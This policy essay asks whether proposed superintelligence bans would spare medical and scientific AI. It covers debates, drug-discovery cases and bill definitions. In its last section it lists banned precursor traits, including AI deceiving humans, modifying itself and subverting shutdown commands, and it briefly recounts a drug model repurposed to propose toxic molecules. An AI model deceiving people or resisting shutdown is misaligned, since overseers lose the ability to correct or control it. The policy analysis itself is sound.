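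The promise to spare medicine and science doesn't help campaigners much in this dispute, because a campaigner who says that AI's skill in biology is itself the danger can't easily promise to leave that skill alone. Londoño's reply applies most strongly to Sanders and Casar, who talk about biology only as a threat. It applies less to the Future of Life Institute, which mainly fears losing control of AI, because a program that designs viruses to kill bacteria could stay under human control.

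### Ball's case against any definition

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In late 2025 he debated the Statement with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's repeat of the episode with a transcript, contains the most developed version of the opponents' case.

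Ball points out that a ban has to be a law, and a law has to define what it forbids. He thinks any workable definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people want. His example is an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years. It also beats everyone at coding and legal reasoning and speeds up AI research. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. In practice, he says, legislators would allow GPT-6 and decide that GPT-7 was too frightening.

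He adds that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. A government that banned it would have to license a group to do that research, and that group would hold a monopoly, perhaps a global one. Scientists outside the group, including medical researchers, would presumably depend on whatever it chose to share.

The Statement might permit Ball's imaginary system, because being the best at mathematics, law and coding falls short of outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Ball worries about what will happen when politicians turn that phrase into a statute. The Sanders-Casar bill, less than a year later, partly confirmed his worry, since a system like his would easily match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

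Tegmark replied that the law would be easy to write because it need not define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms they won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to convince independent experts that a new system would not cause them. He compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and cited thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, as a warning. He wrongly said it harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s and most of the affected babies were born in other countries, a history that supports his argument better than his own account does.

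With such standards in place, Tegmark said, people would soon be "flooded with all sorts of new medical treatments", and only the race to superintelligence would slow noticeably. He again cited AlphaFold as an example of beneficial AI that isn't particularly risky. He would rather spend 20 years building superintelligence safely than rush to build it in three, and use controllable tools in the meantime. Campaigners seldom say how long the wait would be, and 20 years is a long time for people who are already ill.

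Tegmark's answer avoids the problem of definition by replacing the ban with a licensing system. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition itself. Licensing also weakens the promise to spare medicine. Tegmark wants to sort AI into risk classes, with translation software near the bottom, and he said that a state-of-the-art system for protein or DNA synthesis should obviously face more scrutiny. Medical researchers could keep such tools, but they might have to wait for a regulator to approve them.

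Ball thinks waiting for regulators already holds medicine back. He argues that the FDA took shape when people believed a disease was much the same in every patient, so it asks for average results from large groups. Scientists have since learned that one person's cancer differs from another's and may need a personalised treatment, which such trials test poorly. Changing the rules is hard because many people, including those who run the trials, depend on them. Ball doesn't want to abolish drug testing, but he fears that an FDA for AI would likewise lock today's assumptions into law.

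He also expects the new regulator's job to grow. He wouldn't be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court voted on each new model and considered only whether it might take over the world. But he thinks a real panel would include groups with other interests, such as trade unions, and might reject a useful model because it would displace workers. It could reject a model that reads medical scans, for example, if radiologists objected. Tegmark agreed that the process could become very political, and said he would be happy to start with a light rule requiring only that companies make a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the government.

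Ball's account of the FDA is the most specific explanation any of these opponents gives of how a rule delays a cure, but it also weakens the objection that a ban would delay cures. If the design of clinical trials is what keeps personalised cancer drugs from patients, drugs developed by a superintelligence would have to go through the same trials, and banning it would cost patients less than Castro suggests. Ball could answer that better AI would make reform more urgent or, as he believes, that computing has done more for medicine than biology has.

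Ball's strongest evidence against a clean line between general AI and scientific tools came up while he was explaining how somebody might make a virus. He had opposed an early Californian bill on AI risks in 2024, but changed his mind about the danger when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He said such a model can reason about biology and also operate tools such as AlphaFold. A chemist looking for a drug would want the same combination. Campaigners present AlphaFold as the alternative to general AI, but in Ball's account general AI also uses it.

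Shapira thought the whole disagreement came from the two men's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% without regulation. Ball said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Nearly any delay to medicine looks justified at Tegmark's estimate and unjustified at anything like Ball's.

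The debate also suggests that the carve-out message had not reached many people. Tegmark complained that many people he speaks to in Congress think the only choice is between more AI and less AI. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, did understand the message, and signed the Statement while "more passionate than ever about AI doctors". Yet he dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI because he thinks patients should have a right to try unapproved medicines, and he concedes Ball's point that turning the Statement into policy won't be easy.

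### Disputes about the line that do not mention medicine

Other critics object to the definition of superintelligence without mentioning patients. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argued that no technical, scientific or legal test can establish when a model has become superintelligent, and concluded that a broad ban would end the improvement of AI models. He was writing about the Sanders proposal and Alex Sobel's British bill, which ControlAI supports. He proposed regulating what AI does instead of how intelligent it becomes, which is fairly close to what Tegmark told Ball.

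Miotti wrote later the same month that the ban is "not about AI in general", and described superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. That description makes the difference clear to a general reader, but it would not settle a court case, because every company would say that it can control its own product.

The Sanders-Casar bill is more open to criticism because it also forbids systems with "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that today's leading models already have these traits, going by the sponsors' own description.

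Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejected a proposed ban but found a carve-out appealing. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he wrote that a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI, imposed by one country alone, was too broad. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities. He suggested that they borrow some wording from Anthony Aguirre, who would let work continue on "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and on systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers of more capable systems would first have to satisfy an independent authority that they could control those systems.

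Marcus praised the condition for ending the ban, not the exemption for narrow tools that came with it. He printed the sentence about the independent authority in bold and left the one about narrow tools in ordinary type. He explained that he liked having a high bar that companies could meet, instead of the bill's prohibition, which only Congress could lift.

### Opponents who make cures their own cause

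In Townhall on 14 November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told AI companies to stop racing toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own successors, "and start curing disease". But he does not want a ban. He praised the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September partly because it avoids stalling superintelligence while China continues, and he believes superintelligence can deliver much of what its makers promised.

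Thayer therefore divides computing power by how companies use it, rather than dividing AI systems by type as Tegmark does. He cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run AI for users, and says the rest goes towards the race for self-improvement. He wants President Trump to convene a second accord in which each company commits at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary people. The outside evaluators whom the companies agreed to admit under the first accord would check the figure, so Congress would not need to create an agency or pass a rule.

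Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research, to concentrate on curing cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the programme, which he calls a down payment. He acknowledges that Richard Nixon's war on cancer and Joe Biden's Cancer Moonshot both failed to achieve their goals. He thinks this attempt could succeed because a lack of computing power, rather than a lack of ideas, may now limit biomedical discovery.

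Thayer offers no evidence for that. Dario Amodei instead attributes the problem to scarce talent, and Emma Pierson attributes it to trials and data. Thayer's deadline is also very optimistic. It is a little over two years away, while even Amodei allows five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

The 75% rule is easier to check than a definition of superintelligence. But it wouldn't do much for cancer patients by itself, because a company could meet it by using AI to answer more office emails. Training a large new model for drug discovery might count against the target, since training is not serving users. Thayer's plan would still appeal to politicians because they could oppose runaway AI and promise to cure cancer without voting to prohibit anything.

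On 26 September 2026, Alexandra Stinson, also writing in Townhall, replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown. She complained that people who generalise about AI fail to separate "general-use LLMs" (large language models) from valuable tools made for one industry. An emergency doctor she quotes applies the word "AI" to software that flags a nodule on a scan, software that drafts his notes, and the frontier models that raise fears of engineered pathogens. Campaigners make the same complaint when they say that superintelligence and medical AI are different.

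Most of her examples support the campaigners. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. In September it authorised Queen of Hearts, which reads heart tracings for signs of heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. Google's AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA may affect gene activity. Testing all nine billion possible mutations in a laboratory would be impossible. A ban on superintelligence would not obviously affect any of these tools.

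She then drops her own distinction between general models and hospital software. She mentions that OpenAI has described general-purpose AI already being used in antibiotic discovery, and her article ends by telling readers not to slow down AI, with no exception for general models. Someone who began with her distinction could reasonably have asked Amodei to slow the frontier models and leave hospital software alone.

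She does raise one problem that no legal exemption can solve. She argues that alarm about frontier AI could make patients, doctors, hospitals and investors distrust medical software that nobody has proposed to restrict. If she is right, a campaign against superintelligence could harm patients before any law passes. Campaigners therefore also have a reason to keep praising medical AI, because otherwise the public hears only the alarm.

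### Ten replies compared

| Date | Reply | What it answers | Treatment of the promise to spare tools or medicine | Disputes the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Oct 2025 | Mindplex | The Statement | Leaves out the paragraph on tools | No |
| Late 2025 | Ball, in The Cognitive Revolution | The Statement | Hears it from Tegmark, does not challenge it directly | Yes |
| 4 Dec 2025 | Castro, in a summary by ITIF | Calls for a ban | Absent from the summary | No |
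| 13 Aug 2026 | Londoño | Sanders's call for a pause | Not mentioned | No |
| 3 Sept 2026 | Castro, for ITIF | Sanders-Casar bill | Sponsors' summary makes no promise | No |
| 3 Sept 2026 | Marcus | Sanders-Casar bill | Recommends Aguirre's exemption for narrow tools | Partly |
| 10 Sept 2026 | Raus | Sanders's and Sobel's proposals | Not mentioned | Yes |
| 26 Sept 2026 | Stinson, in Townhall | Amodei's call for a slowdown | Draws a similar line herself | No |
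| 14 Nov 2026 | Thayer, in Townhall | The companies' race to self-improvement | Not mentioned; adopts cures as his own goal | No |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Reason | Sanders-Casar bill | Sponsors' summary makes no promise | Yes |

According to the exposure claim, promising to spare medicine leads opponents to attack the boundary between banned and permitted AI. Four of the ten opponents in the table dispute that boundary at least in part, but only Ball and Raus were answering proposals whose backers had made such a promise, and neither quotes it. Marcus and Reason criticized the boundary in a bill whose summary made no promise about medicine. A campaign can evidently invite this attack just by proposing a definition. The promise might still make the attack more damaging, but no opponent in the table uses it that way.

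If the promise to spare medicine and science defuses the objection about delayed cures, opponents who have heard it should move on to other subjects. Mindplex, Ball and Raus do concentrate on other subjects, mostly China, the definition of superintelligence and the dangers of regulation. But Mindplex's author would probably have done so anyway, and Raus may never have come across the promise. When an opponent doesn't mention the promise, we can't tell from the text alone whether they ignored it or hadn't heard of it.

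These ten articles were picked because they bear on the question, so they can't show how common any of these responses is. Six were written in response to Sanders's pause, his bill or the AI companies, so their writers did not clearly have the promise to contend with. Castro's two pieces, one written after the Statement and one after the bill, come closest to a fair comparison. He relied on medicine more heavily in the second, when there was no promise to contradict him, as the defusing claim predicts. However, the first is a short summary of a longer article, and by September 2026 he was also writing for politicians preoccupied with the cost of living, to whom cheaper and better health care would appeal anyway.

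## Whether medical discovery depends on general-purpose AI

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre cite AlphaFold to argue that medicine can advance without general AI. Dean Ball points out that general models can now run AlphaFold. Actual projects are better evidence than slogans, and by late 2026 there were enough to compare, although the companies that sell the AI wrote several of the accounts of them.

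### How AlphaFold works and where it stops

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory, for example by scattering X-rays off a crystal of it, can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape instead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made the program famous.

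AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms, lined up so that matching positions share a column. The related sequences contain evidence of the protein's folded shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, since otherwise the protein might stop working. If two distant columns keep changing together, those positions are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

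One part of AlphaFold's neural network, the Evoformer, keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for its estimate of how each pair of positions relates, and uses each table to correct the other. A later part turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates for all of the protein's atoms except hydrogen, according to the review *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*. AlphaFold also rates its confidence in each stretch of the prediction.

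In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold beat the other methods by a wide margin. Its developers have since put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, according to another review, *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. A biologist who once needed a year to determine a protein's shape can now often look up a prediction. The predictions vary in quality, though. When DeepMind first ran the program on nearly all human proteins, it gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

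AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. These predictions are closer to what a chemist needs to know than a protein's shape alone, and the program is still narrow. But structure prediction is one early step of many in making a drug. A structure doesn't show which protein a drug should target, whether blocking that protein will help patients, or whether a molecule that fits it will damage the liver.

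### From DNA mutations to hospital scanners

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, helps with an earlier step, finding out what goes wrong in a disease. About 98% of human DNA contains no instructions for making proteins. Much of it affects when and where genes switch on, and many mutations linked to disease lie there. AlphaGenome takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how active the genes will be in different kinds of cell. It takes in such a long stretch because the DNA that controls a gene can be very far from it. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the mutation and compares the two predictions.

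The developers trained AlphaGenome on laboratory measurements from human and mouse cells. In their own evaluations it matched or beat the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests, according to The Independent's *Google unveils AI that can predict how DNA mutations cause disease*. Natasha Latysheva, one of the developers, said it could help cancer researchers find the few mutations that drive a tumour among the many that are harmless. Ben Lehner, a Cambridge researcher who tested it but did not help build it, told AFP that it performs very well, according to Geo News' *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome*.

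In September 2026 DeepMind ran AlphaGenome on every possible single-letter change in the human genome. There are about three billion letters and each can change to three others, which makes nine billion predictions. Kohli and Avsec (2026) announced the resulting database in *AlphaGenome Atlas*. Geneticists used to need programming skills and a lot of computing power to use the model, but now they can look up a mutation in a web browser. Tuuli Lappalainen, a geneticist whose laboratory had used AlphaGenome for a year, said in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* that it was not a "holy grail". Most of the predictions will never be checked by experiment, and their main use is to help researchers decide which mutations are worth testing.

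Narrow AI is much more common in hospitals. The FDA keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that use AI, last updated on 4 September 2026, according to its announcement log, *CDRH New* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy that works for drug companies, gives the updated total as 1,614, the figure Alexandra Stinson cited. The FDA authorised 335 of these devices in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades up to 2015. About three quarters are for radiology.

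The list supports the campaigners in one respect. Researchers examined 1,016 of the authorisations up to December 2024 and found no large language models, so until then medical devices had developed without the technology that worries campaigners most. That is changing. In 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that sorts urgent scans with a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. That August, the FDA asked for advice on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including AI agents.

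But the 1,614 devices should not all be counted as medical advances. About 97% of AI devices reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an older device. In a review of 691 of them, randomised trials were cited for only 1.6%, and patient outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%. A campaigner can use the list to reassure a radiologist, but not someone waiting for a cure, because these devices don't discover drugs.

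### General-purpose models in the laboratory

The OpenAI case study that Stinson mentioned in Townhall, *How a researcher uses Codex and ChatGPT* (2026), describes an antibiotics laboratory that uses general-purpose AI but searches for new molecules with its own specialised models. The laboratory is run by César de la Fuente, a bioengineer who searches the genomes of living and extinct organisms for molecules that kill microbes. His team trained deep-learning models to recognise promising sequences, which can cut the first stage of the work from years to hours.

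ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex help with work that supports the search. They help biologists write programs and programmers learn biology, and De la Fuente tries out hypotheses on ChatGPT. People still have to test whether a candidate kills the microbe and whether it harms human cells, and De la Fuente says he always checks the AI's answers. OpenAI doesn't name a molecule that ChatGPT found or estimate how much time it saved. Without ChatGPT, the laboratory would probably work more slowly, but it would still have its search method.

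Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company asked two of its models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. Many modern drugs work this way. People were barely involved after the opening prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

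Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, which makes this stronger evidence than a company's account of its own experiments. But the success rate varied from 90% on some targets to zero on others. Several targets were standard and had been studied extensively, so the models may have had published work to draw on. A binder is only a starting point for a drug, because it may break down in the blood or provoke the immune system.

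Adaptyv Bio expects this kind of research to combine generalist models that plan the work, specialist models that predict and design proteins, and automated laboratories that test the results. This is close to what Ball described. Biomni, a Stanford system that runs on Claude, already works in a similar way. According to Anthropic, it gives one AI agent access to hundreds of biological databases and programs because researchers spend a lot of time choosing them and learning to use them.

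Some products are hard to classify as narrow or general. OpenAI's GPT‑Rosalind, for example, is much more specialised in its purpose than in its abilities. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents it as a model for biology and drug discovery, which sounds like the specialised AI that campaigners promise to protect. But OpenAI also calls it a frontier reasoning model, and an update described in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* added the general model GPT-5.5's ability to write code and use tools on its own.

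Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. In another trial, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it a question that his group had already answered in unpublished work, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After two days its top-ranked answer matched his. Several of the clues were in published papers, including his own group's, so the system had mostly combined existing findings.

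### The disputed enzyme

Debate over what AI finds by itself became much more heated on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". About 950 Claude agents had searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study.

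The enzyme was a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the genes for this enzyme and an unknown protein. CRISPR also has repeated DNA next to protein genes, and the sequences between its repeats determine which DNA it cuts. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, which it named ART.

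Anthropic's human scientists did the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that ART may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but the scientists don't know what it does in nature. Anthropic released the results as a preprint, before peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might lead to a new way of editing genes.

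A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules associated with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, according to the Russian-language The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He also says his group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude and worries that Anthropic used them for training.

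Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. That doesn't address Mestre's complaint, which is about unpublished drafts. But the company also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, which would address the complaint if true. An outside auditor could search the training data for his drafts. Until someone does, there is no good reason to treat the discovery either as Claude's alone or as a copy.

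If Claude found the system independently, it took less than a day to reach something close to what a group of specialists had worked on for four years, though presumably not full-time. That would support Amodei's prediction that a large population of AI researchers could make discoveries much faster. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the announcement mainly shows that Claude can find and extend other people's ideas.

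Mestre's work does not give campaigners a clear example of research without general AI. He noticed the enzymes before Anthropic had released Claude, but he then worked with the company's models constantly for three years. He has since said he is moving to other AI models.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern expects agents to outperform tools partly because a system learns faster if it chooses its own experiments. Suppose a chemist has a thousand possible doses of an antibiotic and wants the lowest one that kills a microbe. A tool that only analyses tests chosen at random would need most of the thousand to be sure. A system that chooses each test can start in the middle, discard half of the doses and repeat. It needs about ten tests, because halving a thousand ten times leaves roughly one. Biology is messier than this example, but choosing the tests still gives an advantage.

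His other reason is speed, and Anthropic's enzyme search is a good example. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they did about 20,000 hours of work, too much for anyone to have approved each step.

But choosing the next experiment doesn't require general intelligence. A program of a few lines can halve a list of doses, and more complex narrow programs can choose the next batch of molecules to test. How much human approval slows research also depends on how long each experiment takes. If cells need a week to grow and a scientist takes an hour to approve the next batch, approval adds less than 1% to the time. If the experiment is a simulation that takes one second, the same hour makes the process thousands of times slower. So Gwern's argument is strong for searches inside a computer and much weaker for work with cells, animals or patients.

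People can also keep control by reviewing the shortlist before anything is tested. A scientist couldn't have checked 200,000 genes, but in an afternoon she could have reviewed the 20 that Claude selected. She couldn't easily have known whether the agents had discarded a better one, but she would have decided what happened in the laboratory.

The reply becomes weaker as laboratories automate. If robots run thousands of experiments overnight, waiting until morning for approval could delay each round by half a day. Anthropic still relies on people to carry out its experiments, but Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment. Commercial pressure also seems to support Gwern's argument, since OpenAI soon gave Rosalind, its specialised biology model, the abilities of an agent.

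### One drug from target to trial

Rentosertib is one of the best-documented drugs developed with AI. Insilico Medicine designed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. The company's software ranked possible targets using biological data and scientific texts, and chose a protein called TNIK. Another program generated molecules that might block the protein, and chemists made and tested them. Insilico had a drug candidate after about 18 months, by early 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

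The first volunteers received the drug in late 2021. Insilico tested its safety in healthy people and then in 71 patients in China. In results published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. Choosing the target and the molecule took a year and a half, but testing had already taken more than four years, and the drug still needed larger trials before regulators could approve it.

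Other AI drugs have done worse. The company Recursion used AI to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the project in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

| Step | What narrow AI speeds up | What general-purpose AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Ranking genes, mutations and proteins | Reading papers, combining clues | Proving that the target affects the disease |
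| Finding its shape | Predicting the structure | Running the prediction software | Measuring uncertain regions |
| Designing a molecule | Generating and scoring candidates | Planning the search, writing code | Making and testing each batch |
| Cell and animal tests | Predicting some side effects | Analysing results, drafting reports | Waiting for cells and animals to respond |
| Clinical trials | Little so far | Paperwork | Recruiting, treating and following patients |
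| Approval | Very little | Drafting documents | Regulators' review |

A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target to US approval, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). If a typical drug takes 12 years, four of them before trials, an AI that eliminated those four years would save a third of the time. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, said in October 2025 that AI can't speed up clinical trials, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). As an example of AI's benefits, he cited a study report that took minutes instead of several days.

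Only one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. An AI that raised this to two in ten would double the number of new medicines without shortening any trial. Picking better drugs could therefore matter more than finding drugs faster. This is also the best way to reconcile Kauderer-Abrams's view with that of Amodei, who blames slow trials mostly on weak drugs.

Narrow AI might help researchers choose drug targets. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as drugs without it. AlphaGenome could help researchers find more such targets, though nobody has yet shown that drugs chosen with it do better. General-purpose models could also help by combining genetic evidence with other published research on a disease. Neither kind of AI has a strong enough record in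 clinical trials to show which would help more.

### Whether researchers with tools are enough

Aguirre's premise that scientists need powerful tools rather than artificial colleagues fits the evidence so far fairly well. Researchers used specialised software to bring rentosertib into trials, and people ran the laboratory experiments even where AI agents made most of the decisions. For a patient who is already ill, the longest wait is for trials, which neither specialised nor general-purpose AI has shortened much.

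But the premise is only convincing if "tools" includes general-purpose models about as capable as those of 2026. De la Fuente's biologists use ChatGPT to write programs, and Mestre used Claude on the enzymes he accuses Anthropic of claiming. A campaign that mentions only AlphaFold describes how laboratories worked in about 2021. A ban that spared only narrow AI would take away models that many researchers use every day, and opponents could easily find scientists to say so. Letting researchers keep the models they already have would avoid most of that loss.

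Campaigners have less support for their claim that medicine will never need general-purpose AI. Amodei's forecast is about AI that nobody has built, so the modest record of today's models can't refute it. The best evidence for his forecast would be a general-purpose model whose chosen drugs passed trials much more often than one time in ten. Drugs that entered trials in 2026 probably won't provide that evidence until the 2030s, and governments will have to decide about a ban before then.

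## Which medical and scientific systems a ban would catch

Hardly any system in a laboratory or hospital outperforms all humans at everything. Medical researchers therefore have more reason to study which precursors each proposal restricts than how it defines superintelligence, which is what campaigners and critics mostly argue about. Depending on those restrictions, a ban could allow AlphaFold but stop the next general model that a drug company was waiting for, or allow general models but forbid a program that helps to design viruses.

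Lawmakers have introduced two such bans, and neither is likely to pass soon. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, but it faces long odds in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). On the day Alex Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not back it, though ministers might consider narrower measures on national security. The bills' wording still matters because ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

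### What counts as superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement has the highest threshold. It covers only AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it restricts no precursors. Read literally, it would permit a model that surpassed every chemist but was poor at writing fiction.

Anthony Aguirre sets a lower threshold, because he would prohibit a system with his three properties even if it only matched human experts. He would also cap computation, whatever a system's purpose, at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

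Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a "broad range of domains or tasks". The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also used the word "exceeds".

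If mental work were divided into a hundred domains, the earlier wording could ban a model that equalled people in thirty of them, since thirty is arguably a broad range. Under the later wording, the model would have to beat people in more than fifty. Daniel Castro and Gary Marcus, who both criticised the proposal on 3 September, were therefore responding to a wider definition than the one the sponsors introduced.

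Neither version specifies which humans the model has to beat. A chatbot that does better than the average adult in most school subjects may still do worse than the best specialist in each. The Statement requires a system to outperform all humans, but under the Act a court might have to decide which humans to use for the comparison.

The earlier summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. That would matter to hospitals, because a company can turn a general model into a medical assistant by instructing it to answer only health questions, and a user who removed the instruction would have the general model back. The later release leaves out the phrase about modification, though it may still be in the bill. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, however narrow its other skills.

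The British bill defines superintelligence only by the danger it poses. ControlAI wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The version Sobel introduced has an almost identical definition, judging by the quotation in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, though the rest of the text may have changed.

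This definition doesn't depend on how good a system is at science. It would allow a program that discovered a hundred drugs a year if the program could not threaten the state, but ban a much less intelligent one that could disable the police. An amendment Sobel had backed to give ministers an AI "kill switch" was narrower in one respect. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that could "autonomously" compromise national security and also escape human oversight. The bill's definition omits "autonomously", so it might also cover an obedient system that a person could turn against the authorities.

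### The six traits in the American bill

The Act would ban many systems that are not superintelligent. Reason reports that the Act defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and companies could not use such a system internally.

The traits include hacking and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. The remaining trait may be resisting shutdown, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had listed "subverting shutdown commands" on 3 September among the abilities the ban would cover.

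The phrase "could lead to" is very broad, since a larger memory or a better method of planning experiments could lead to superintelligence in some sense. This breadth causes few problems if only the six listed traits count. If they are examples, a regulator might treat other improvements as precursors too, and a developer of medical software could not know in advance which ones.

The weapons trait is the most serious problem for medicine. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had altered their drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic. The program was narrow and took no actions in the world, so it fits the campaigners' idea of a medical tool, but it could have helped someone design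 a chemical weapon.

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar described this part of the bill more mildly, as a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. That prohibition would not affect drug researchers, but a ban on every system capable of helping to design such weapons could, because a system may have that capability even if its owner only uses it to look for medicines. Much would depend on how much help counts as uplift, since a biology textbook also helps a little.

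Reason objects, based on the sponsors' 23 September release, that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research.

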